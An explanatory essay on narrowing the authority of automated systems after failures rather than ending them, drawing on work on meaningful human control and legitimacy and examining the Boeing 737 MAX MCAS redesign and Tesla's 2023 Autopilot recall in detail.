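# Partial rollbacks: narrowing what an automated system may do instead of switching it off

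## What a partial rollback is and what it can restore

When an automated system causes harm, the people who run or regulate it can end it or keep it but allow it to do less. Australia's government eventually ended Robodebt, a scheme that calculated welfare debts by computer and billed people for them. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, US regulators let the plane fly again with MCAS, the flight-control software that had pushed the nose down in both crashes, still on board. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors already on the aircraft instead of reading only one at a time, and had limited how often it could act.

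Automated authority is what a system may decide or do without a person acting first. A partial rollback reduces this authority after a failure but keeps the system in use. Termination ends the system's use for good. Grounding an aircraft while engineers rewrite its software is a suspension, which can lead to either result.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to drop harmful algorithms, makes a similar distinction between repair, which tries to improve a system, and abandonment, which ends a type of automation altogether. The decision to abandon comes from above, usually after calls from below. A partial rollback is a repair that reduces a system's authority, whereas many other repairs leave that authority unchanged and some increase it.

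### Kinds of narrowing

Operators and regulators narrow systems in five main ways, and they often combine them.

- They improve the inputs. Software that needs two sensors to agree, as MCAS now does, cannot act on one faulty reading. Engineers call this sensor redundancy.
- They set activation limits, which are rules on when, where, how often or how strongly a system may act. The US military restricted automatic fire by its Patriot missile batteries in 2003, after the batteries had hit friendly aircraft.
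- They require human confirmation, so that a decision takes effect only once a person approves it. Michigan put a human reviewer behind its unemployment-fraud system after false accusations.
- They monitor the supervisor. Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, strengthened the checks on whether the driver was paying attention.
- They allow the system in fewer places or to fewer users. The robotaxi company Cruise halved its fleet in 2023.

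Better inputs and driver monitoring count as narrowing only in a slightly stretched sense. A second sensor only stops the software from acting on a single reading. Driver monitoring lets the car do everything it did before, as long as the driver passes the check.

### Meaningful human control

Whether any of these changes puts people back in control depends on what control is. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control but struggled to define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account that much later work uses. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it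 responds to reasons and is the person's own. An action driven by a phobia fails the first condition, and one caused by brainwashing fails the second. The paper applies both conditions to systems made up of people and machines, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. A good record is therefore not enough to show that a system meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that appeared to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Flight software with a broken sensor has a similar problem,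 since it responds to a reading that no longer matches the aircraft's actual position.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so the condition is not met. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

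On this account, putting a person "in the loop" does little to ensure control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on affects the outcome, but may lack the information, options or presence of mind to control it. A system can also be under human control without a person close to the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under meaningful human control if planners gave it separate lanes, where it would not encounter them. Limiting where a system operates can therefore be a form of control, even when nobody supervises each decision.

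In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved each action, but if she reviewed only its overall patterns, she would miss much of what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of particular correspondence. They propose that she set rules, constraints and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the part people do worst over long periods, because their attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. This is a problem for driver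 monitoring, which is meant to support people in that part of the job.

The 2018 account acknowledges a weakness, which is that it does not specify whose reasons a system must track. A system may ignore its operator and still qualify if it follows the reasons of a designer or a legislator. It may even qualify while serving bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable for that reason. Tracking is therefore rather easy to claim, since almost any limit follows somebody's reasons. Tracing is harder to fake because it requires naming a specific person.

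Control also has a physical side. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with automated steering that, without warning, steered towards a collision with a motorcyclist, so the driver had to steer away. In one mode, driver and automation pushed on the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way once the driver pushed harder than a small threshold. The more the two forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions, and drivers described resistance to their steering as a loss of control. The participants were young and came from one university, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. A driver in a partly automated car is legally responsible throughout, but whether they can act on that responsibility depends on the forces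 on the wheel and the few seconds they have to respond.

### The moral crumple zone

A change that adds a person without giving them control can leave that person worse off than before. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the failure takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

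One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that they were blamed while others were overlooked, including the designers of the control room, the regulators, and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

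Human confirmation carries the same risk. If a reviewer must approve hundreds of decisions a day from a screen that shows little except the machine's conclusion, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) will push the reviewer towards approving even wrong decisions, which will then carry the reviewer's signature.

### Legitimacy and its repair

A system can also regain acceptance, which is separate from control. Discussions of acceptance usually start with the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which defines legitimacy as a widespread perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by some society's norms and beliefs. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, shortens this to perceived appropriateness. Suchman's 1995 paper also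 distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy rests on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy exists when people find a practice comprehensible or take it for granted.

Suchman wrote about the legitimacy of organisations, but Deephouse and colleagues note that people judge practices and structures in the same way, so the idea can reasonably be applied to an automated system. Such a system's legitimacy is the general belief that using it is proper, whether or not that belief is well founded.

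*Using Discourse to Restore Organisational Legitimacy* (Beelitz and Merkl-Davies, 2012) draws on Suchman's account and related ones to describe how an organisation repairs its legitimacy after a failure. The organisation tries to separate the failure from the rest of what it does, and offers an excuse, a justification or an apology. It then admits that a limited part of its operations was flawed, and visibly corrects that part with small, closely tailored changes. It may also appoint monitors, or distance itself from discredited people or procedures, for instance by replacing an executive.

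Research on legitimacy separates substantive responses, in which an organisation really changes what it does, from symbolic ones, in which it only appears to. A partial rollback can look uncomfortably like a symbolic response. This doesn't prove that any particular rollback is symbolic, because an honest repair would look much the same from outside. Beelitz and Merkl-Davies found the symbolic kind when they studied Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, in the six months after an incident at one of its German nuclear plants. Its chief executives adopted the language of stakeholder engagement, which signalled change while the status quo held. Beelitz and Merkl-Davies conclude that the executives were manufacturing consent to the plant's continued operation. They studied what executives said in public, so their evidence is much stronger on persuasion than on the engineering of the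 plant.

### Control, safety and acceptance

A partial rollback can give people more control, or it can make a system safer without giving anyone more control. It can also restore legitimacy. Reports of a "fix" tend not to distinguish between these effects.

A second sensor can improve safety without increasing human control. It prevents accidents that begin with one bad reading, even if no pilot knows the software exists. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system tracks the facts better, but the tracing condition is unchanged. Control can also increase without any gain in safety. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, notes that meaningful human control does not imply that human judgment is always superior to automated performance. The operators at Three Mile Island could override the safety system, and they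 used that power to switch off the pumps that would have cooled the core.

Either improvement can earn an operator legitimacy if the public learns of it and judges it correctly. But an operator can also gain legitimacy without making either improvement, when people see a new reviewer or warning light and assume that it works. So renewed public acceptance is weak evidence that a system has become safer.

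### When to narrow and when to end

The general case for narrowing is that the system does some good and whatever replaces it may be worse. Ending an automated system hands the task back to clerks or drivers, who make errors of their own, or leaves it undone. George and colleagues mention, for example, that early deployments of fully automated driving have reduced some types of crash, and a ban would give up that benefit. A regulator can also watch how the system performs under a limit and then tighten or relax the limit. The argument is strongest where investigators know what went wrong and a limit can block it. It is weaker where only the operator has compared the system with its substitutes, since the operator usually has a stake in the answer.

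The case for termination begins when the fault lies in the system's purpose or legal basis. Deephouse and colleagues use an older distinction between performance and value challenges. In a performance challenge, critics say an organisation has failed to deliver what it promised. In a value challenge, they dispute the mission itself, however well the organisation carries it out. Better sensors and closer supervision address a performance challenge, but not the objection that an agency had no right to demand the money in the first place. An unlawful demand remains unlawful even if a reviewer confirms it.

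Governments do end such systems. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) examined automated decision systems that public bodies had given up. Carnegie UK (2022), which published the work with the research group Data Justice Lab, counted 61 cancelled projects across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. In an essay on the same research, *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, the researchers complain that the people affected have too little democratic say in whether governments use these systems at all, as well as how. Narrowing a system tends to treat the question of whether to use it as settled. The 61 cases show that termination is a practical option, but not how often it is the better one, because we can't tell from them how many projects a narrower version would have rescued.

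### Five questions for any rollback

Five questions help to establish what a given rollback achieved.

1. What authority did the change remove? The answer should name something that the system could do alone before and cannot do alone now.
2. Did the change address the mechanism that failed? A human reviewer does not correct a wrong formula, and a second sensor is of no use to a driver who has stopped watching the road.
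3. Who can now intervene, and with what information, time and power? The operators at Three Mile Island had the power and lacked the information.
4. Who can undo the limit? If the operator can lift it with a software update, it may last only as long as the operator finds it convenient. A regulator's order is harder to shed.
5. What outcome data exist? Rates of crashes, false accusations or overturned decisions, from before and after the change, are worth far more than a description of the new safeguard, especially when someone other than the operator collected them.

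## Boeing 737 MAX: a second sensor and a limit on activation

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Two of the planes crashed within minutes of take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation authorities grounded the model worldwide and began letting it return to service about 20 months later, with a much weaker MCAS.

### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

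The MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to FAA (2020), the review the US Federal Aviation Administration published when it cleared the aircraft to fly again, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual conditions, such as just before a stall. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. US rules require the pilot's pull on the column to get heavier as this angle increases, which makes it harder to stall by accident.

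Boeing met the rule with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to lower the nose, so a pilot who wanted to keep the nose up had to pull harder. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. At low speed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full movement took a little over nine seconds.

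Pilots could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches under their thumbs, which move the stabiliser and override the computer. They could also cut power to the stabiliser motor with a pair of switches on the console between the seats. But pulling back on the column, the natural response to a dropping nose, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS has to act while the pilot is pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection during MCAS commands. The FAA describes this in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that set the legal conditions for the aircraft's return.

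The MAX has two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, which are vanes on either side of the nose that line up with the airflow. In the original design, only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, so a faulty vane could have no effect on MCAS on one flight and trigger it on the next.

Boeing relied on a single vane because it had underestimated the danger of a false activation. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" failure, not a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). This classification allowed a less rigorous analysis. Boeing therefore never tested the full 2.5-degree movement, or repeated false activations, in a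 flight simulator, AirlineRatings reports in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. It also assumed that pilots would respond to any change in flight conditions within three seconds.

Some of the people who should have caught this didn't know that Boeing had significantly increased MCAS's ability to lower the nose. The aviation news service AIN (2020), citing a review by a US government Inspector General, reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not.

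### The first crash

On 28 October 2018 mechanics replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. After the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down three times on the next flight, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. In their fault report, they did not mention that they had cut the power or that the stick shaker, a stall alarm that vibrates the control column, had run for the whole flight.

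Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The bad reading set off the stick shaker again, along with warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose. The captain trimmed it back up, but MCAS lowered it again about five seconds after he released the switches. The flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands.

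For most of the flight, the captain's corrections offset the system's nose-down commands. About a minute before the end, he handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. In 47 seconds, four commands moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units on the cockpit's trim scale (one unit is one degree) to 0.3, almost fully nose-down, while the first officer pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

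### A directive that relied on the pilots

In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA told crews to follow a revised checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The crew of the flight before the accident had used the existing checklist successfully, so the FAA concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario". One crew's success was weak support for that conclusion, since the other crew to meet the same fault in the same aircraft had crashed.

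The FAA regarded the directive as an interim measure and told Boeing to address the software. The directive was not a partial rollback, because it left MCAS with all of its automated authority in the meantime and made pilots responsible for catching its errors.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. According to preliminary findings summarised by EASA, the left vane read 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off and the right vane read 15.3. Four automatic nose-down commands followed, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew countered with electric trim, then carried out the runaway-stabiliser checklist and moved the switches to cutout, as the directive required. They found that the manual trim wheel, the hand-turned backup, was not working. The aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

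This crew used the procedure, but it did not save them. One reason is the design of the cutout switches. On older 737s, one switch disabled the automatic commands and the other disabled the pilots' thumb switches. On the MAX each switch disables both, so a crew that shuts off MCAS also loses its own electric trim and has to turn the wheel by hand. One person who commented on the FAA order said that moving the stabiliser one degree takes 15 turns of the wheel, so undoing one full MCAS command would take nearly 40. The FAA attributes the heavy wheel forces on the Ethiopian flight to a stabiliser far out of position combined with excessive speed. The checklist was therefore most useful in the first seconds, when the crew knew least about what was wrong.

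EASA found that the many simultaneous alerts in both accidents also made it harder for the crews to identify the cause, and that the crews had not received adequate training on how MCAS behaved. An alert that the two vanes disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional gauge, which about a fifth of airlines had done. Boeing discovered this mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

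Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The final Ethiopian report names only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, in comments it publicised in NTSB (2023). The Board may be right about the investigation, but that would not justify the directive, because poor performance by the crew would be further evidence against a safeguard that relied on them performing well.

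### The redesign, step by step

The software the FAA approved in November 2020 reduces MCAS's authority in several ways. Most of the figures below come from the FAA review.

Each flight control computer now compares the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer turns off MCAS and the older speed-trim function it belongs to for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

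When the two readings are close enough, the computer uses the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result, rather than an average. If the last result was 5 degrees and one vane holds steady at 5 while the other swings between 3 and 7, the result stays at 5. This filters out small oscillations from a single faulty vane, which comparing the two readings would miss.

MCAS may now act only once for each high-angle event. The measured angle of attack must rise from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up, and MCAS cannot act again until the angle has dropped well below the threshold. If the pilot uses the thumb switches during a command, MCAS pauses. It may then continue, but the total trim for the event cannot exceed that of a single command, at most 2.5 degrees. Once the angle falls, MCAS reverses its nose-down trim.

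A separate cap covers several such events in a row. If the stabiliser ends up a set distance from its position when MCAS first acted, the computer shuts down MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect the cap to be reached, given the other changes.

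The next addition deals with faults in the computers. While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely remote failure inside a flight control computer that could have moved the stabiliser, requiring a timely response from the crew. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, the computer that found the difference takes over and blocks the other's commands. This monitor covers all trim commands, including those unrelated to MCAS.

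Boeing also made the vane-disagreement message standard. It appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Technicians had to test both vanes on every aircraft and separate some wiring that broke an existing rule. The FAA revised the checklists and required pilots to train on the changes, including in a full flight simulator.

### One bad sensor under the old and new logic

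Suppose a pilot is flying a climb by hand with the flaps up, at a true angle of attack of 5 degrees. The left vane reads 25 degrees, which is 20 too high, and the right vane reads 5. Suppose also that the MCAS threshold lies between the two readings.

Under the old logic, MCAS does nothing if the right computer is in charge. If the left one is, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. When the pilot trims back up and releases the switches, MCAS resets, and five seconds later it issues a new command of up to 2.5 degrees. In one early round on the Lion Air recording, the captain's trim input ended at about 35 seconds past the minute, and MCAS started again at 40.

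A pilot who recovers the full 2.5 degrees each time is safe but has to keep correcting. One who recovers only 1.5 degrees loses a degree per round, and after five rounds the stabiliser is five degrees out of position. A pilot who held the column and left the trim alone would have faced only one command, because using the trim switches re-armed the system.

The aviation analyst Bjorn Fehrm regards this reset as the decisive flaw. In *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, Fehrm (2020) argues that a single nose-down movement of about 2.4 units is fully controllable, and that MCAS took its reset rule from the speed-trim function, where the rule made sense. On this view, a few lines of code would have prevented both crashes. The arithmetic supports him on the stabiliser, but the crews would still have had to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds. In its own simulator sessions, EASA found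 that the original checklist for unreliable airspeed, which crews eventually reach after a vane failure, created an excessive workload by itself.

The two readings differ by 20 degrees, far more than the new logic's limit of 5.5, so the computer turns MCAS off and warning lights come on. The one-activation rule would probably have stopped MCAS even without this check, because a vane that has read too high since take-off never crosses the threshold from below and so never triggers it. The pilot still feels the column vibrate and sees a message that the vanes disagree, but the stabiliser does not move.

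An error of 4 degrees would pass the comparison, and MCAS would keep using slightly inconsistent readings. The FAA tested offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the aircraft safe at those offsets. A tighter limit would catch smaller errors, but it would also shut MCAS down over ordinary differences between two working vanes.

### What a third sensor would add

If the two vanes read 25 and 5, the computer can detect the disagreement but not which vane is wrong. With a third reading of 6, it could discard the 25 and continue operating. The families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and the British Airline Pilots Association were among those who asked for at least three values. Some suggested calculating the third from other flight data instead of fitting another vane, since vanes are exposed to weather and birds.

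The FAA refused, saying that a third value would mainly keep MCAS available. Under its rules, a system must keep working after a single failure only if the aircraft cannot fly and land safely without it. The 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the computer may stop using it when the vanes disagree. This reasoning is sound for MCAS but less complete for the pilots, who also need to know which airspeed and altitude readings to trust. A third source might help them find out.

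Comparing two vanes offers no protection if both fail in the same way at the same moment. This is somewhat more plausible than two random errors matching, because a vane that breaks off always produces a high reading as a counterweight inside the sensor drops. A flock of birds that broke off both vanes together could in principle produce two high readings that agree. If the strikes came one after the other, the first would already have disabled MCAS. The FAA considers simultaneous, symmetrical damage very unlikely, and adds that the limit on activation would still allow MCAS to act only once, which pilots could counter with the column.

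MCAS can still operate on one sensor, as an exception to the two-sensor rule. If the electrical circuit of one vane fails, the aircraft detects the fault and discards the reading, and MCAS uses the remaining vane for the rest of the flight. The British pilots' association and Turkey's aviation authority were among those who raised concerns about MCAS remaining available after sensor failures. The FAA reasonably replied that a second, undetected failure on the same flight was extremely improbable, and that it would also cause only a single, controllable activation.

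### Whether Boeing could have removed MCAS

Several commenters on the order wanted MCAS removed entirely. The FAA said that removing it without a comparable replacement would make the aircraft break the rules on how the control column must feel, and Boeing had not offered a replacement.

The European regulator, EASA, began by asking why the aircraft needed MCAS and found that it plays only a limited role. EASA's test flights confirmed that the MAX needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control, but they also showed that the aircraft remains stable without it and can still fly and land safely.

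The best-known proposal to remove MCAS came from Jim Marko, a manager at Canada's aviation regulator, Transport Canada. In November 2019 he emailed colleagues in the United States, Europe and Brazil that "MCAS has to go". The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, obtained the email and his slides. Marko was troubled that new problems kept appearing in the revised software, and doubted that anyone could be sure of having "wrapped a net around anything that can go wrong". He considered the cap on stabiliser movement ineffective in the version then under review. He also cited an urgent need to restore the confidence of regulators and the public. He proposed accepting that the MAX would handle slightly differently from its predecessor in some conditions.

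Transport Canada replied that the email was a working-level discussion that the agency had not systematically reviewed, and the FAA described it as part of a thorough process. Neither agency addressed the substance of the email. A panel of international authorities had suggested that a MAX without MCAS might not meet the handling rules, so removing the system would probably have required an exemption or another change to the aircraft.

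Marko was right that a simpler system has fewer ways to go wrong, and the findings about flight without MCAS supported him. The argument against him is that the rule exists for pilots who approach a stall by mistake, and that regulators who had just missed a fatal flaw were badly placed to waive safety rules for the same aircraft. His narrower complaint about the cap was weakened somewhat when the FAA later reported that the revised limit had performed acceptably in tests and analysis. His broader worry about unforeseen interactions is harder to resolve by testing.

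As a compromise, the FAA allows an aircraft to finish its flight without MCAS if a disagreement between the vanes shuts the system down. The airline must then repair the aircraft before it carries passengers again.

### Other objections

Many commenters on the order wanted an off switch for MCAS alone, or a return to the older arrangement, in which pilots could cut off the computer and keep their electric trim. The FAA replied that the new software turns MCAS off automatically when it detects a fault, and that the thumb switches for electric trim then still work. If the monitors miss a fault, the crew would again have to give up electric trim to stop the motor.

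Pilots then have to use the manual trim wheel, and several pilots' unions asked whether everyone could turn it. The FAA measured the strength of a range of men and women, and flew tests with the stabiliser farther out of position than any failure of the new MCAS could put it. It concluded that turning the wheel did not require exceptional strength. EASA also accepted the forces, assuming crews use the new procedures and training.

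The two regulators disagreed about whether pilots could silence a false stick shaker alarm by pulling its circuit breaker, as pilots had requested. The FAA declined, partly because some pilots cannot easily reach the breakers from their seats. EASA included the option in its procedure to reduce the crew's workload. EASA also limited where the MAX may be used, in addition to what its software may do. It banned the aircraft from a class of approaches that require very precise navigation, because EASA's simulator tests had not fully shown that the MAX could fly them safely after a sensor failure.

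*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned paper on the website of the US Senate's commerce committee, makes a more general criticism. It lists the certification rules that the original design appears to have broken, including the rule that an aircraft must survive any single failure in its flight controls without exceptional piloting. It then objects that the redesign substitutes better procedures and training for a cockpit that meets the latest rule on alerts.

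EASA's findings partly support this. Boeing had used a provision that lets a new version of an old aircraft keep systems certified under older standards, so the MAX did not need the modern, centralised alerting system that the current standard requires. EASA found several weaknesses in the old system, addressed them temporarily with new checklists, and got Boeing to agree to a full study of the alerts within 12 months of the aircraft's return. It did not consider the old system unsafe, because the previous 737 model had flown with it for many years.

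### The record since the return

The evidence for the return to service came mainly from tests. The FAA reports that its staff did more than 60,000 hours of work, including about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and the analysis of more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing. Boeing therefore did most of the testing, although a board with members from NASA and the US Air Force reviewed the redesign, and EASA's pilots flew many of the critical scenarios.

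In the four years after the FAA lifted its ban, no MAX crashed because of MCAS. The best-known accident of those years, the in-flight blowout of a side panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, had nothing to do with flight-control software. This record is reassuring but limited evidence about the new logic, because MCAS should never act in normal flight and almost none of those flights tested it. Better evidence would be how often the vanes disagreed enough to shut MCAS down, and how the crews coped. The aircraft records a maintenance item each time this happens, so airlines should be able to count the cases.

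In 2021 EASA announced that Boeing had agreed to a further safety change, the "AOA Integrity Enhancement", to make angle-of-attack data more reliable and reduce the crew's workload after a vane failure. Boeing was to build it into the 737-10, a longer version of the MAX, and then fit it to aircraft already in service. In August 2026 Boeing's web page *Additional Updates* still described the change as under development. It is to include software that detects false readings, a simpler display of information and, as pilots requested in 2020, hardware that lets crews silence persistent false alerts.

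The regulators did not consider this enhancement necessary for a safe return, and the limits on MCAS do not depend on it. Boeing had to install those limits before any aircraft could carry passengers, and they were ready in 2020. Boeing promised to add the enhancement afterwards, and was still working on it more than five years later.

### How much control the pilots gained

The FAA says the new software "minimizes dependence on pilot action". Its stated aim was that safe flight should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a checklist after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. This reverses the approach of the 2018 directive. The aircraft is safer mainly because other software now limits MCAS. That software received most of the authority that MCAS lost. It can shut MCAS down without anyone's approval, and pilots cannot turn MCAS back on during the flight.

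Adding a second sensor and limiting activation was probably the right choice. The accidents had shown how little a crew can do with a few seconds and a dozen simultaneous alarms, so asking for more vigilance would have repeated the mistake of relying on the crew. Driver-assistance systems in cars raise the same problem, because the main remedy has often been to monitor the driver more closely.

Some of the changes give the pilots more control. The cap guarantees that a pilot can hold the aircraft level with the column alone, even before working out what is wrong. The thumb switches no longer re-arm the system that the pilot is trying to stop. The FAA also made these limits compulsory, so neither Boeing nor an airline can quietly lift them.

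Before the first crash, neither the flight manual nor the training for the MAX covered MCAS. Pilots were legally in command of a system that most of them had no way of knowing about, which made it easy to blame them afterwards, as Boeing at first did. One account of meaningful human control requires someone to understand the system and answer for it, and the pilots could not have met that requirement. They now practise with MCAS and with a runaway stabiliser in a simulator before they fly the aircraft. They also need to remember that pulling back on the column still does not stop the stabiliser while MCAS is moving it.

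## Tesla Autopilot: the 2023 driver-monitoring recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The recall tightened the checks on whether the driver was paying attention, but left the software able to do almost everything it had done before. Boeing and the FAA, by contrast, made the 737 MAX safer mainly by taking authority away from its software. US investigators had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which a driver's misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. Less than five months after the recall, they opened a second investigation, into whether it had worked.

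### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Autopilot consists of two features running at once. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows the car to hold its distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the car industry's automation scale, which means the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to supervise it constantly and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

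Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the filing that began the recall, describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for keeping their hands on the wheel at all times, watching the road and intervening when necessary. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere.

A driver can override Autopilot at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. This safeguard relies on the driver paying attention, and someone with little to do for an hour tends to look at something else. The car therefore checks for hands on the steering wheel, and some models also use a cabin camera to help judge whether the driver is attentive.

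### How investigators sorted 956 crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA22002. Fortune (2022) reported some early findings, which suggested that Autopilot's check on the driver was poor. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing to avoid the crash. In the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, too late for anyone to react.

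NHTSA went on to review 956 crashes, up to the end of August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Its staff studied video, event recorders and data logs in detail for 446 of them. For the other 510, which were more recent, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

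| How NHTSA classed the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated to the inquiry | 81 | 7 |
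| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside 489 of these crashes and based its case on the 467 in the top three rows. Those 467 included 13 fatal crashes, all frontal collisions, which killed 14 people. Another 16 fatal crashes were among those it set aside. In 11 of these 16, NHTSA judged that another vehicle was at fault, or that Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. NHTSA therefore did not attribute every death in a Tesla to Autopilot, although the 131 crashes with too little data leave some doubt about the true total.

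### Drivers who passed the check

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which the driver would have had at least ten seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 156 metres in five seconds. Vehicle data also showed how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82 per cent of these, and steered equally late or not at all in 78 per cent.

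In July 2023 a Tesla Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The crash was fatal, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Four months earlier, in North Carolina, another Model Y travelling at highway speed had seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. Both crashes happened on roads where traffic or pedestrians could cross the car's path.

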